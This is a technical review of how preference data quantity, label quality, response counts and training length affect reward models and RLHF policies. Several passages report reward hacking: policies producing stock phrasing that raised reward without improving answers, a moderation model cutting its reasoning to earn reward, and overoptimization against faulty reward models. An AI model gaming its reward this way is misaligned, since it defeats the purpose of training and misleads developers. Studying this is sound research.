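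StackExchange was chosen as the source of preference pairs after separate reward models were trained on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The StackExchange model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site scored 83.3%, so the advantage did not come from a wide range of topics.

The effect of adding more StackExchange pairs depended on the kind of test:

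| Kind of test | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (well-written answers that are wrong, incomplete or off-topic) | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Objective (mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers) | No improvement on any test | Slight improvement on two tests, decline on some harder ones | Improves throughout |
| Subjective (opinions of people or of GPT-4) | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

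Length partly explains the last row. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the longer-preferred pairs then stayed roughly constant, while accuracy on the shorter-preferred pairs rose with the logarithm of the data. The model therefore learned from much of the later data to stop relying on length. But many of the people and models behind the subjective tests favour long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that no longer does so will disagree with them more often. When Wang and colleagues corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion one on these tests, but more data still did not help, for reasons they leave open.

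The choice of judge also affected when more training data stopped helping. In one experiment, the 72-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 256 responses to each prompt. Results peaked at 600,000 training pairs on AlpacaEval, a benchmark whose AI judge chooses the better answer, while they kept improving until 10 million pairs on Arena Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers.

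Forum pairs were also useful as preparation for training on comparisons between AI assistants' responses. The table shows Arena Hard scores when 7-billion-parameter reward models chose among 64 responses:

| Assistant pairs | Without forum pairs | After 15 million forum pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | 67.9 | 72.1 | 4.2 |
| 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.6 | 2.2 |

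The forum pairs helped most where assistant pairs were scarce. They were not a full replacement, since 800,000 assistant pairs alone gave a higher score than 15 million forum pairs followed by 7,000 assistant pairs. (The three assistant datasets differ in quality as well as size.)

### Curating 40 million existing pairs

Skywork, a Chinese AI company, tried to improve existing data instead of collecting more. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Over 99% of the pool contained prompts or responses written by language models.

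The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs and ran for eight rounds, each with four steps:

1. Human annotators checked a sample of pairs. They had guidelines written for each pair and could use search engines and language models, but made the final decision themselves.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones.
3. For each pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They also retrieved some for pairs it got right with little confidence.
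4. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

The second stage needed no human work. A pair stayed if the best reward model so far matched its existing label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, also filtered the data.

To measure the effect of curation, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the pairs accumulated by each round, using an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. These are their average benchmark scores:

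| Training pairs | Seed set | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Same, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

They then added about 12 million more pairs from the second stage. Training with the original labels produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the seed set, but scores continued to rise with curated labels.

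The last row helps explain why the uncurated data failed. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs raised the score by 4 points in round 8, so many of those labels must have been wrong. Left unchanged, they would have counteracted the correct labels. However, the steady gains after curation are not due only to the larger volume of data, because each round added pairs that resembled the current reward model's mistakes.

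Careful labelling made a large difference to the reward model, which started at a score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 when they also had search engines and other tools. The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so only the 3.2-point gain stands out clearly.

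An annotated pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At those prices, the invented project's 12,000 comparisons would cost $1,200 to $8,400. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, so they probably produced roughly 100,000 labels for $10,000 to $70,000. The true cost was higher, since some researchers also labelled pairs without pay.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the first 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Training on all the popular open preference datasets together gave an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. However, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that combining two well-regarded datasets beat using either one alone for every base model they tried. One dataset was stronger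 on safety and the other on factual accuracy.

The Skywork results also make it unlikely that human opinion is too inconsistent to learn. The best earlier open reward models agreed with about 64% of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 agreed with 77%. More StackExchange data had not helped on subjective tests, which included votes from the same site.

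### How wrong labels shrink the information in a pair

Suppose that, before anyone labels a pair, either response is equally likely to be the better one. A label that is always right then provides one bit of information. If labels are wrong at random in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, each provides only

$$I(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

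bits. The error rates below come from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues labelled their human-checked pairs again by several methods. They count any disagreement with the checked label as an error, although the checked labels are not perfect either.

| Labelling method | Wrong labels | Bits per label | Labels carrying as much information as 1,000 correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models guided by human examples, objective questions | 7% | 0.63 | 1,600 |
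| People without AI tools, objective questions | 19% | 0.30 | 3,300 |
| Language models alone, objective questions | 25% | 0.19 | 5,300 |
| Language models alone, subjective questions | 37% | 0.05 | 20,300 |

If a quarter of the labels were wrong, the hypothetical project's 12,000 comparisons would contain no more information than about 2,300 correct ones. Reducing the error rate to 7% would add as much information as collecting 28,000 more comparisons at the old error rate.

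This loss may not show up in accuracy. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in their four datasets, and in 13 of 16 cases the reward model kept more than 90% of its original accuracy. In the worst case it kept 79%. If the original accuracy was 70%, it would fall to about 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The Bradley-Terry model explains why wrong labels often don't reduce accuracy. If one response is clearly better but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the reward difference that best fits the labels is $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.6 with 7% wrong labels and 1.1 with 25%. The better response still receives the higher reward, so accuracy need not fall, but the reward model becomes less confident. Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels.

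Real errors are spread unevenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, a 2026 paper, reports that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose half the labels are coin flips and the other half are always right. The overall error rate is again 25%, but the average label carries 0.5 bits of information instead of 0.19 if the developer can tell the halves apart. Discarding the random half would then lose no information. Liu and colleagues did something similar by prioritizing objective, uncontroversial pairs and dropping those that annotators could not decide.

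Another option is to record how strong each preference is. In *ResponseRank* (2025), a reward model that used agreement between annotators as a measure of strength matched standard training on RewardBench with about 30% fewer pairs. Measuring agreement takes several labels per pair, though, so the reduction in labels may be smaller or absent. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights training data by how useful it is instead of keeping or discarding it.

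Random errors average out with enough data, but a bias that labellers share, such as a liking for long answers, does not. Liu and colleagues also noticed that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features, such as text format.

### Pairs that teach little even when the labels are right

New pairs can add little to training if the reward model already orders them correctly. In the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair's influence on training is proportional to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred response's lead in reward. A pair whose responses get equal rewards has a weight of 0.5, and one that the model already orders correctly with a lead of 4 has a weight of 0.018, so it would take about 28 of these easy pairs to match the influence of one tied pair. Many near-identical prompts also add little once the model has learned the first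 few. Liu and colleagues therefore searched for pairs similar to the model's errors.

Very similar responses cause a different problem, because there may be no real preference to learn. Liu and colleagues found many pairs in which both responses asked the user for clarification in slightly different words. But selecting pairs with less similar responses does not reliably help. When Shen and colleagues tried it with the number of pairs held fixed, their 350-million-parameter model often improved, but models with a billion parameters or more changed little.

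Pairs may also come from prompts or models unlike those used in policy training. When Malik and colleagues used a reward model trained on one set of prompts to train a policy on another, the policy's results dropped significantly. *CodeScaler* (2026) avoids part of this mismatch for programming tasks. It builds pairs from responses that a policy produces during reinforcement learning, which range from poor to good, and labels them using unit tests.

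### Why higher accuracy need not produce a better policy

The most direct evidence comes from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used nine leading reward models to score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and made a separate set of preference pairs from each model's scores. They then used DPO to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy on each set, and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena.

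The original policy had a rating of 1178, and the trained ones ranged from 1172 to 1216. Four of the nine trained policies rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The reward model behind one of those four had scored about 94% on RewardBench. Among these leading reward models, higher RewardBench scores tended to go with worse policies. Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of a policy's rating, especially when Frick and colleagues used each reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories instead of its average. The size of that correlation is uncertain because the study had only nine trained policies and used votes from one site for both the test and the outcome.

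Malik and colleagues found that the value of a reward model's accuracy depends on how developers use it. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. When they trained policies by PPO with 17 of the models, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, as long as the reward model suited the policy. Reward models built on a different base model from the policy's often gave little improvement, even when they scored higher.

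A fixed test also cannot include the overrated responses that a policy may drift towards during PPO. In *R-Align* (2026), two AI judges with similar benchmark accuracy each supervised the training of an 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than RewardBench scores.

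Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of reward differences. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), how quickly a response becomes more likely depends on how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. A reward model can order every pair correctly and still train the policy slowly if its scores are nearly equal. This is one way noisy labels can do harm without reducing accuracy. With a fixed KL penalty, halving all reward differences has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty. Versions of GRPO that divide rewards by their spread within each group avoid this problem.

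Large improvements in a reward model can still carry over to the policy. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with four of their reward models and averaged the results over four chat benchmarks:

| Reward model | Reward-model score | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork, 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork, 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
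| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better reward models gave better policies in every case, and the new 4-billion-parameter model improved both policies more than the older 27-billion-parameter one did. The best reward model for the Qwen policy was built on Llama, so a reward model and its policy don't always need to share a base model. An earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model raised the Qwen policy's score by 5.9 points but lowered the Llama policy's by 1.6, a difference no one could have predicted from its benchmark score.

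## Is it better to add prompts or responses per prompt?

For reward models, extra labels are usually better used on new prompts than on more responses to existing ones, although going from two responses per prompt to about four sometimes helps. In policy training, a batch can contain many prompts with one response each or a few prompts with many responses. Several responses per prompt are better than one, but most of the benefit comes from the first few.

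### Labelled data for reward models

Hou and colleagues compared adding questions with adding solutions per question, using a set of 11,000 mathematics questions. They trained one series of reward models on all the questions, with 5, 10, 20 or 40 sampled solutions to each. They trained the other series on 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from one-eighth of the set to all of it. The smallest dataset in each series had 55,000 solutions, either 5 for each of 11,000 questions or 40 for each of 1,375. Each reward model then picked the best of 4 or 64 answers to problems from MATH-500, a standard test set.

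When two datasets were the same size, the one with more questions produced the better reward model. The gap was wider when the reward model chose among 64 answers than among 4. The gains from adding questions showed no sign of levelling off by 11,000 questions. However, the labels recorded whether each solution was correct rather than which of two solutions was better, so the result may not carry over to chat.

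In fact, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, got the opposite result on conversations from HH-RLHF. They trained policies directly on ranked responses and held the number of ranked responses at 48,000. A separate reward model scored the results:

| Data | OPT-1.3B, trained on rankings | LLaMA-7B, trained on rankings | LLaMA-7B, trained on top response only |
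|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 prompts, 2 responses each | 53.8 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 16,000 prompts, 3 responses each | 54.7 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| 12,000 prompts, 4 responses each | 55.3 | 57.5 | 56.1 |

The last column suggests one reason for the difference. The policies in that column only imitated the top-ranked response, yet they still gained 1.5 points from longer rankings. The best of four responses tends to be better than the best of two, so these policies had better examples to copy. A reward model doesn't copy its examples, so it would not benefit in the same way.

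The comparison also depends on counting labels by the number of responses ranked. Ranking four responses orders six pairs, so the 12,000 four-response rankings contain 72,000 comparisons, three times as many as the 24,000 two-response rankings. An annotator who judged two responses at a time would need up to five judgements to rank four. At five judgements per ranking, the budget for 24,000 comparisons would cover only about 4,800 four-response rankings.

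Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, also counted one label per response, but they tried much longer rankings. They trained a policy by DPO on the best and worst response to each prompt, and reduced the number of prompts to keep the number of labels fixed. These are the policy's win rates against the SFT model on general instructions (AlpacaFarm) and on the two halves of HH-RLHF:

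| Responses labelled per prompt | Share of prompts used | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 1/4 | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 1/64 | 52.9% | not tested | not tested |

Four responses per prompt did slightly better than two, but 128 wiped out most of the gain. With eight, results improved for helpfulness but got much worse for harmlessness. Jinnai and Honda suggest that a policy can learn to be helpful from a few excellent answers but needs a wide range of prompts to learn what to avoid. The helpfulness result is fragile, though, because more responses brought no improvement according to a second judge model.

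For test sets too, the benefit of more responses per prompt depends on whether the size of the set is measured in responses or comparisons. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) examined how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. With a fixed number of responses in the test set, accuracy usually predicted better when there were more responses per prompt. With a fixed number of pairwise comparisons, that advantage shrank quickly for best-of-N sampling and was not significant for PPO.

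Outside mathematics, the 2026 paper *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* compares ways to divide a fixed number of labels among search queries, where each label marks a passage as relevant to a query. Labelling one passage for every query put relevant results nearer the top than labelling two to four passages for fewer queries. The developer faces the same choice with preference data, though these labels are not preference data.

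### Why another prompt is usually worth more

Suppose a developer wants to estimate a policy's average reward over all the prompts that users might write. The developer draws $N$ prompts at random and samples $M$ responses to each. Some prompts have higher average rewards than others, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of those averages. Responses to the same prompt also differ, with variance $V_{\text{within}}$. The variance of the estimate is

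$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{NM}$$

Extra responses per prompt reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both. If the total number of responses $T = NM$ is fixed, the variance is $(M\,V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}})/T$, which is smallest when $M = 1$. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for the policy gradient, the average that determines how each training step changes the policy.

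*How Low Can You Go* (2026) expresses the loss as an equivalent number of independent responses. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, then $M$ responses to it are worth

$$\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}}$$

responses to different prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, four responses are worth 1.6 and forty are worth 1.95. No number of responses to one prompt would be worth more than two.

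Prompts are not always free, however. Someone may have to write them, remove private information or find an expert who can judge the answers. Let each prompt cost $c_p$ and each response, including its label, cost $c_r$. A budget $C$ then pays for $N = C/(c_p + M c_r)$ prompts, and the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{C}\Big[V_{\text{between}}\,c_p + V_{\text{within}}\,c_r + M\,V_{\text{between}}\,c_r + \frac{V_{\text{within}}\,c_p}{M}\Big]$$

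Only the last two terms depend on $M$. One grows with $M$ and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$M^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}$$

If the answer is below one, the developer should use one response per prompt. More responses per prompt make sense when prompts are expensive or when responses to the same prompt vary a lot.

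For example, suppose a prompt costs $0.90, a labelled response costs $0.10, and rewards vary four times as much within prompts as between them. Then $M^* = \sqrt{9 \times 4} = 6$. This is what a budget of $1,500 would buy:

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Total responses | Variance relative to the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 1.00 |
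| 12 | 714 | 8,568 | 1.12 |
| 24 | 454 | 10,896 | 1.54 |

Using half or twice the best number of responses per prompt raises the variance by only 12%, so a rough guess at the costs and variances is good enough. The developer who chooses 24 responses per prompt gets the most responses for the money but a worse estimate than with 3.

The formula is only a rough guide to how a reward model will improve, because the model has to learn much more than one average. It probably understates the value of new prompts, since they can also cover subjects that the existing ones don't.

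### Comparisons and groups need more than one response

An ordinary comparison needs two responses to the same prompt, so most preference data can't have only one response per prompt ($M = 1$). The nearest equivalent is one pair per prompt. Further pairs from the same prompt give overlapping information. Four responses A, B, C and D form six pairs, but the differences in reward between A and each of the others determine the remaining three differences.

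GRPO also needs at least two responses, because it compares each reward with the group's average. With a single response, the reward is the average and the policy learns nothing. A small group gives a noisy average, which costs roughly one response's worth of information per prompt. If $V_{\text{within}}$ and $V_{\text{between}}$ now describe variation in the policy gradient, the second term of the variance formula becomes about $V_{\text{within}}/(N(M-1))$. For a fixed total number of responses, the best group size is then

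$$M^* \approx 1 + \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}$$

even when prompts are free. This gives groups of 3 if the variance within prompts is 4 times that between them, and groups of 8 if it is 49 times. (The calculation assumes that random variation within each prompt is much larger than the signal.)

Verifiable rewards are another reason to use larger groups. If all the responses to a question are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average. For a question that the policy answers correctly half the time, this happens in 25% of groups of three but under 1% of groups of eight. *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions using a search engine, reports that cutting the group from five to three lowered the score by 0.9 points for this reason. Reward models rarely give two different responses exactly the same score, so the problem should be smaller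 in preference training.

Choi and colleagues checked the variance argument by comparing one response per prompt with eight, keeping the total number of responses fixed. Eight per prompt gave a noisier gradient, especially when the prompts came from several domains. In both cases, the average reward for each prompt came from eight other responses sampled in advance, so the comparison doesn't count the responses needed to estimate that average.

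Their training method needs only two responses per prompt because it predicts the average from the policy's internal activations. In six domains with verifiable rewards, it outperformed a GRPO variant that used eight responses per prompt and the same amount of compute. PPO can also train with one response per prompt because it uses a value function, but that function is usually another large model that developers have to train.

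### More responses during policy training

Hou and colleagues ran PPO with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt. Scores on most benchmarks improved with more responses, with the largest gains between 1 and 4. But on AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of general chat quality, the score fell markedly at 16. The reward also rose faster with more responses, so the drop may have occurred because the policy was further overoptimized by the same training step.

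Their comparison of PPO with GRPO shows how little the later responses added. The SFT model averaged 50.7 on the same five benchmarks, which don't include AlignBench:

| Algorithm | Reward-model size | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9B | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 9B | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| PPO | 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 32B | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Training with four responses per prompt raised the average by 1.3 to 2.9 points, and increasing that to sixteen added only another 0.1 to 1.1. The smallest of these differences could easily be noise.

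The number of prompts in a batch stayed at 128 while the number of responses per prompt rose from 1 to 16, so the batch grew from 128 responses to 2,048. A fair test of adding responses against adding prompts would compare the largest batch with one of 2,048 prompts and one response to each.

The larger batches may also have needed a different learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the policy. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size worked better than keeping it fixed. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that with a fixed learning rate, training with larger batches was slower even though the system generated responses faster. Hou and colleagues describe a constant learning rate, and if they used the same one for every batch size, that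 may partly explain the plateau.

Some of the gain from using two responses per prompt instead of one could also come from reward normalization. Hou and colleagues subtracted the mean reward for each prompt and divided by the standard deviation. That is impossible with one response, so the single-response run must have handled rewards differently.

On four reasoning benchmarks, PPO improved far less than best-of-N sampling with the same number of responses. Best-of-16 has an advantage because it gets sixteen attempts at each test question instead of the trained policy's one. Still, the gap means that the reward model could be used to select better answers than the policy learned to write, so the reward model's errors were not the only limit on PPO's improvement.

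Later experiments have tried larger groups on other tasks. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports results on grade-school mathematics, *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) on locating items on a computer screen, and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) on two moderation tasks. The first two rows are percentages, and the moderation scores run from 0 to 1:

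| Task | 4 responses | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.8 | | 55.3 |
| Locating screen items | 63.4 | 63.3 | | 63.5 | | |
| Moderation, task 1 | | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Moderation, task 2 | | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Three of the tasks level off, but at different points. The number of responses per prompt hardly matters for locating screen items, while the second moderation task improves until 32. In the first moderation task, by contrast, almost all the improvement comes between 16 and 64 responses, so a developer who stopped at 8 because of the mathematics results would have missed it. The moderation experiments are the closest to preference training, since a language model supplied part of the reward by judging answers against a list of criteria. None of the three studies used a reward model trained on human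 comparisons.

The best number of responses per prompt may change during training. The method in *C-GRPO* adjusts this number as training proceeds. It scored 57.2 on the mathematics test, higher than any fixed number achieved, with an average of about 10 responses per prompt.

Cheng and colleagues seem to contradict the variance argument. On fairly easy mathematics problems, changing the number of responses per problem moved the final score by up to 9.2%, while changing the number of problems in each batch moved it by 1.9%. They argue that learning one problem can undo progress on another. Larger groups of responses made progress more even across problems, a benefit that the variance formula leaves out.

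But even runs with few problems per batch eventually covered many different ones, because the team trained its policies on the same 6,000 problems repeatedly. When the team cut the dataset to 500 problems, the best group size fell from 512 to 256, and larger groups led to overfitting. Extra responses were therefore most useful when there were also many distinct problems. The best group size also rose with the computing budget, as it did in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), so a group size chosen for a large project may be too large for a small one.

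### Choosing which responses to label

Generating a response usually costs much less than having a person judge it, so a developer can sample many responses and pay for labels on only a few. Jinnai and Honda generated 128 responses to each prompt and selected two for labelling. They favoured responses that differ from each other but resemble the rest of the 128, which tends to indicate quality.

| Method | Labels per prompt | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
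|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 2 | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| Two selected responses | 2 | 60.3% | 62.1% | 71.6% |
| Best and worst of all 128 | 128 | 67.3% | 64.9% | 72.4% |

For harmlessness, careful selection achieved most of the improvement from labelling everything, with 1/64 of the labels. It did much less for helpfulness. Removing the diversity requirement from the selection rule lowered the AlpacaFarm win rate to 55.3%, below random selection, probably because the two most typical responses were often nearly the same.

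A different approach is to label the pairs the current model is least certain about. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses per prompt, which form 28 pairs, and used DPO's implicit reward to predict the margin in each. Labelling the pair with the smallest predicted margin gave a better policy than labelling a random pair, and labelling the pair with the largest gave a worse one. The model's predictions were right on only 55% of the smallest-margin pairs, so it had a lot to learn from their labels.

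They also ranked pairs by margin across the whole dataset. Training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins gave better results than training on all 20,000. When they collected labels over several rounds, spending more of the budget in the early rounds worked better.

A small margin is not enough by itself, since two almost identical responses also have one. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, combine uncertainty with diversity by using Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about a model's parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the information in a set of comparisons is

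$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta_i\delta_i^{\top}$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the first response in pair $i$ wins, and $\delta_i$ is the list of differences between the two responses' features. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 when one response has a 90% chance of winning. Two responses with the same features contribute nothing, however uncertain the outcome. The method chooses the batch of pairs that makes the determinant of this matrix large, which favours pairs that differ from one another in many ways.

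On HH-RLHF prompts with ten responses each, this method and a version that accounts for earlier labels outperformed the six alternatives tested. Labelling in small batches and retraining the reward model after each batch also helped.

Shen, Sun and Ton also avoided the two-response minimum, by comparing responses to different prompts. In most cases the reward model learned more from each of these labels than from a label on two responses to the same prompt. This would let a developer collect one response per prompt, which is the best number under the variance formula. But the labels came from a reward model, which scores every response on the same scale. People may find it much harder to say whether a good apology letter is better than a good explanation of tax law.

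The experiments by Jinnai and Honda and by Yang and colleagues also used reward models in place of human annotators. Human labels are likely to be least reliable on close pairs, so selecting pairs by uncertainty may save less money in practice than it did in these experiments.

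## Why do RLHF gains level off as training continues?

To test longer training, Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts and ran PPO at a constant learning rate. The reward rose steadily, but scores on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose quickly at first and then barely changed.

The experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that RLHF in its current form cannot benefit from more training data. Each training step used 128 prompts, so one pass over 200,000 prompts takes about 1,560 steps, and the number of steps increased together with the number of fresh prompts. The policy may have stopped gaining from extra steps of any kind, or it may have stopped gaining only from prompts like those it had already seen. The published curves also average several runs with different reward-model sizes and sampling settings,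 and an average can look flat while one run is still improving and another has begun to decline.

Longer training can also make a model worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained policies of about 25 and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance. In their first run, the overall test score peaked at around step 3,500 and then fell. They also found that RLHF did only about as well as sampling five responses from the SFT model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest.

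*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* provides a third example. It trained policies to decide whether online content breaks a rule. The main measure was the share of violations a policy caught when 90% of the items it flagged were violations. This share stayed low with 0.6 to 1.2 billion training tokens and jumped at 2.4 billion. The results at 4.8 and 9.6 billion tokens were too close to tell apart. This was not preference training in the usual sense, and the training sets had only 661 examples for one task and 200 for another. If the token experiment used a set that small, the larger budgets meant repeating the same examples many more times, so the plateau may be weak evidence of what new examples would add.

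### Errors in the reward

One possible cause is overoptimization against a faulty reward model. Shen and colleagues compared the effect of different scorers by tracking test scores on the tasks that each one supervised:

| Scorer | Examples of tasks | Test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model, or a judge comparing each response with the best of several SFT responses | Creative writing, role-play | Rose until about step 2,100, then fell |
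| Judge comparing each response with a true answer | Mathematics, logic | Rose until about step 2,800 |
| Automatic verifier | Programming | Rose throughout training |

Scores improved for longer when the scorer relied less on learned preferences. The team also read highly rewarded responses. Many were worse than the reference responses that the judge had ranked below them, and some contained stock phrasing that raised the reward without improving the answer.

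However, the comparison mixes the type of reward with the type of task. Programming may offer more room for improvement than role-play, whichever type of reward is used. The tasks also shared one policy, so training on programming problems could have made its creative writing worse.

*Nemotron-Cascade* offers a little evidence from within a single task, mathematics. It used a preference reward model for general chat and rule-based checks for mathematics. In early experiments, leaving mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage, where the preference model scored them, lowered results on a mathematics competition test by 2%. More generally, prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Both findings suggest that bad rewards were the cause, although a 2% drop is small enough to be noise.

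Better reward models delay overoptimization but don't eliminate it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the reward model between rounds of policy training and checked the results with a gold reward model. Overoptimization decreased from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold one, but improvements began to level off after three rounds.

Gains can level off even when the reward has almost no errors. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on problems with known answers for 20 passes through the training set. For the first five passes, success on the training problems and on the separate MATH-500 test rose together. After that, training success climbed from 68.7% to 77.1% while the test score stayed at around 72%. The model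 was getting more reliable on problems it had practised, but this no longer helped it solve new ones.

Reward hacking can also occur when labels are correct. When the content-moderation team rewarded only the final verdict, performance soon stopped improving and the model learned to give almost no reasoning, cutting its explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Rewarding explanation length and quality as well raised one policy's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.49 to 0.61.

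Reward errors are therefore a good explanation for why scores fall late in preference training and why rewards rise while benchmark scores don't, but they cannot be the only reason gains level off.

### Less variety among responses

A policy learns by comparing its own responses, so some of them need to be better than others. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ shows why. Let $s = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $s$ means stronger optimization, and let $\pi_s$ be the best policy at that strength. Differentiating its average reward with respect to $s$ gives

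$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r] = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(r)$$

The average reward on a prompt rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards among the policy's responses to that prompt. If all the responses earn nearly the same reward, optimizing harder barely raises the average.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy starts out correct half the time. Raising $s$ in steps of one takes its success rate from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3 even though the reward is perfect. A benchmark that also contains problems the policy never solves would level off below 100%. (With normally distributed rewards the variance would stay constant and the gains would not shrink, so this kind of plateau depends on the rewards having an upper limit.)

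Nearly equal rewards also slow policy training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that the spread of rewards depends on both the reward model and the policy, so the same reward model can give widely spread rewards to one policy's responses and nearly equal rewards to another's. A reward model that worked well at the start of training may therefore stop being useful as the policy changes.

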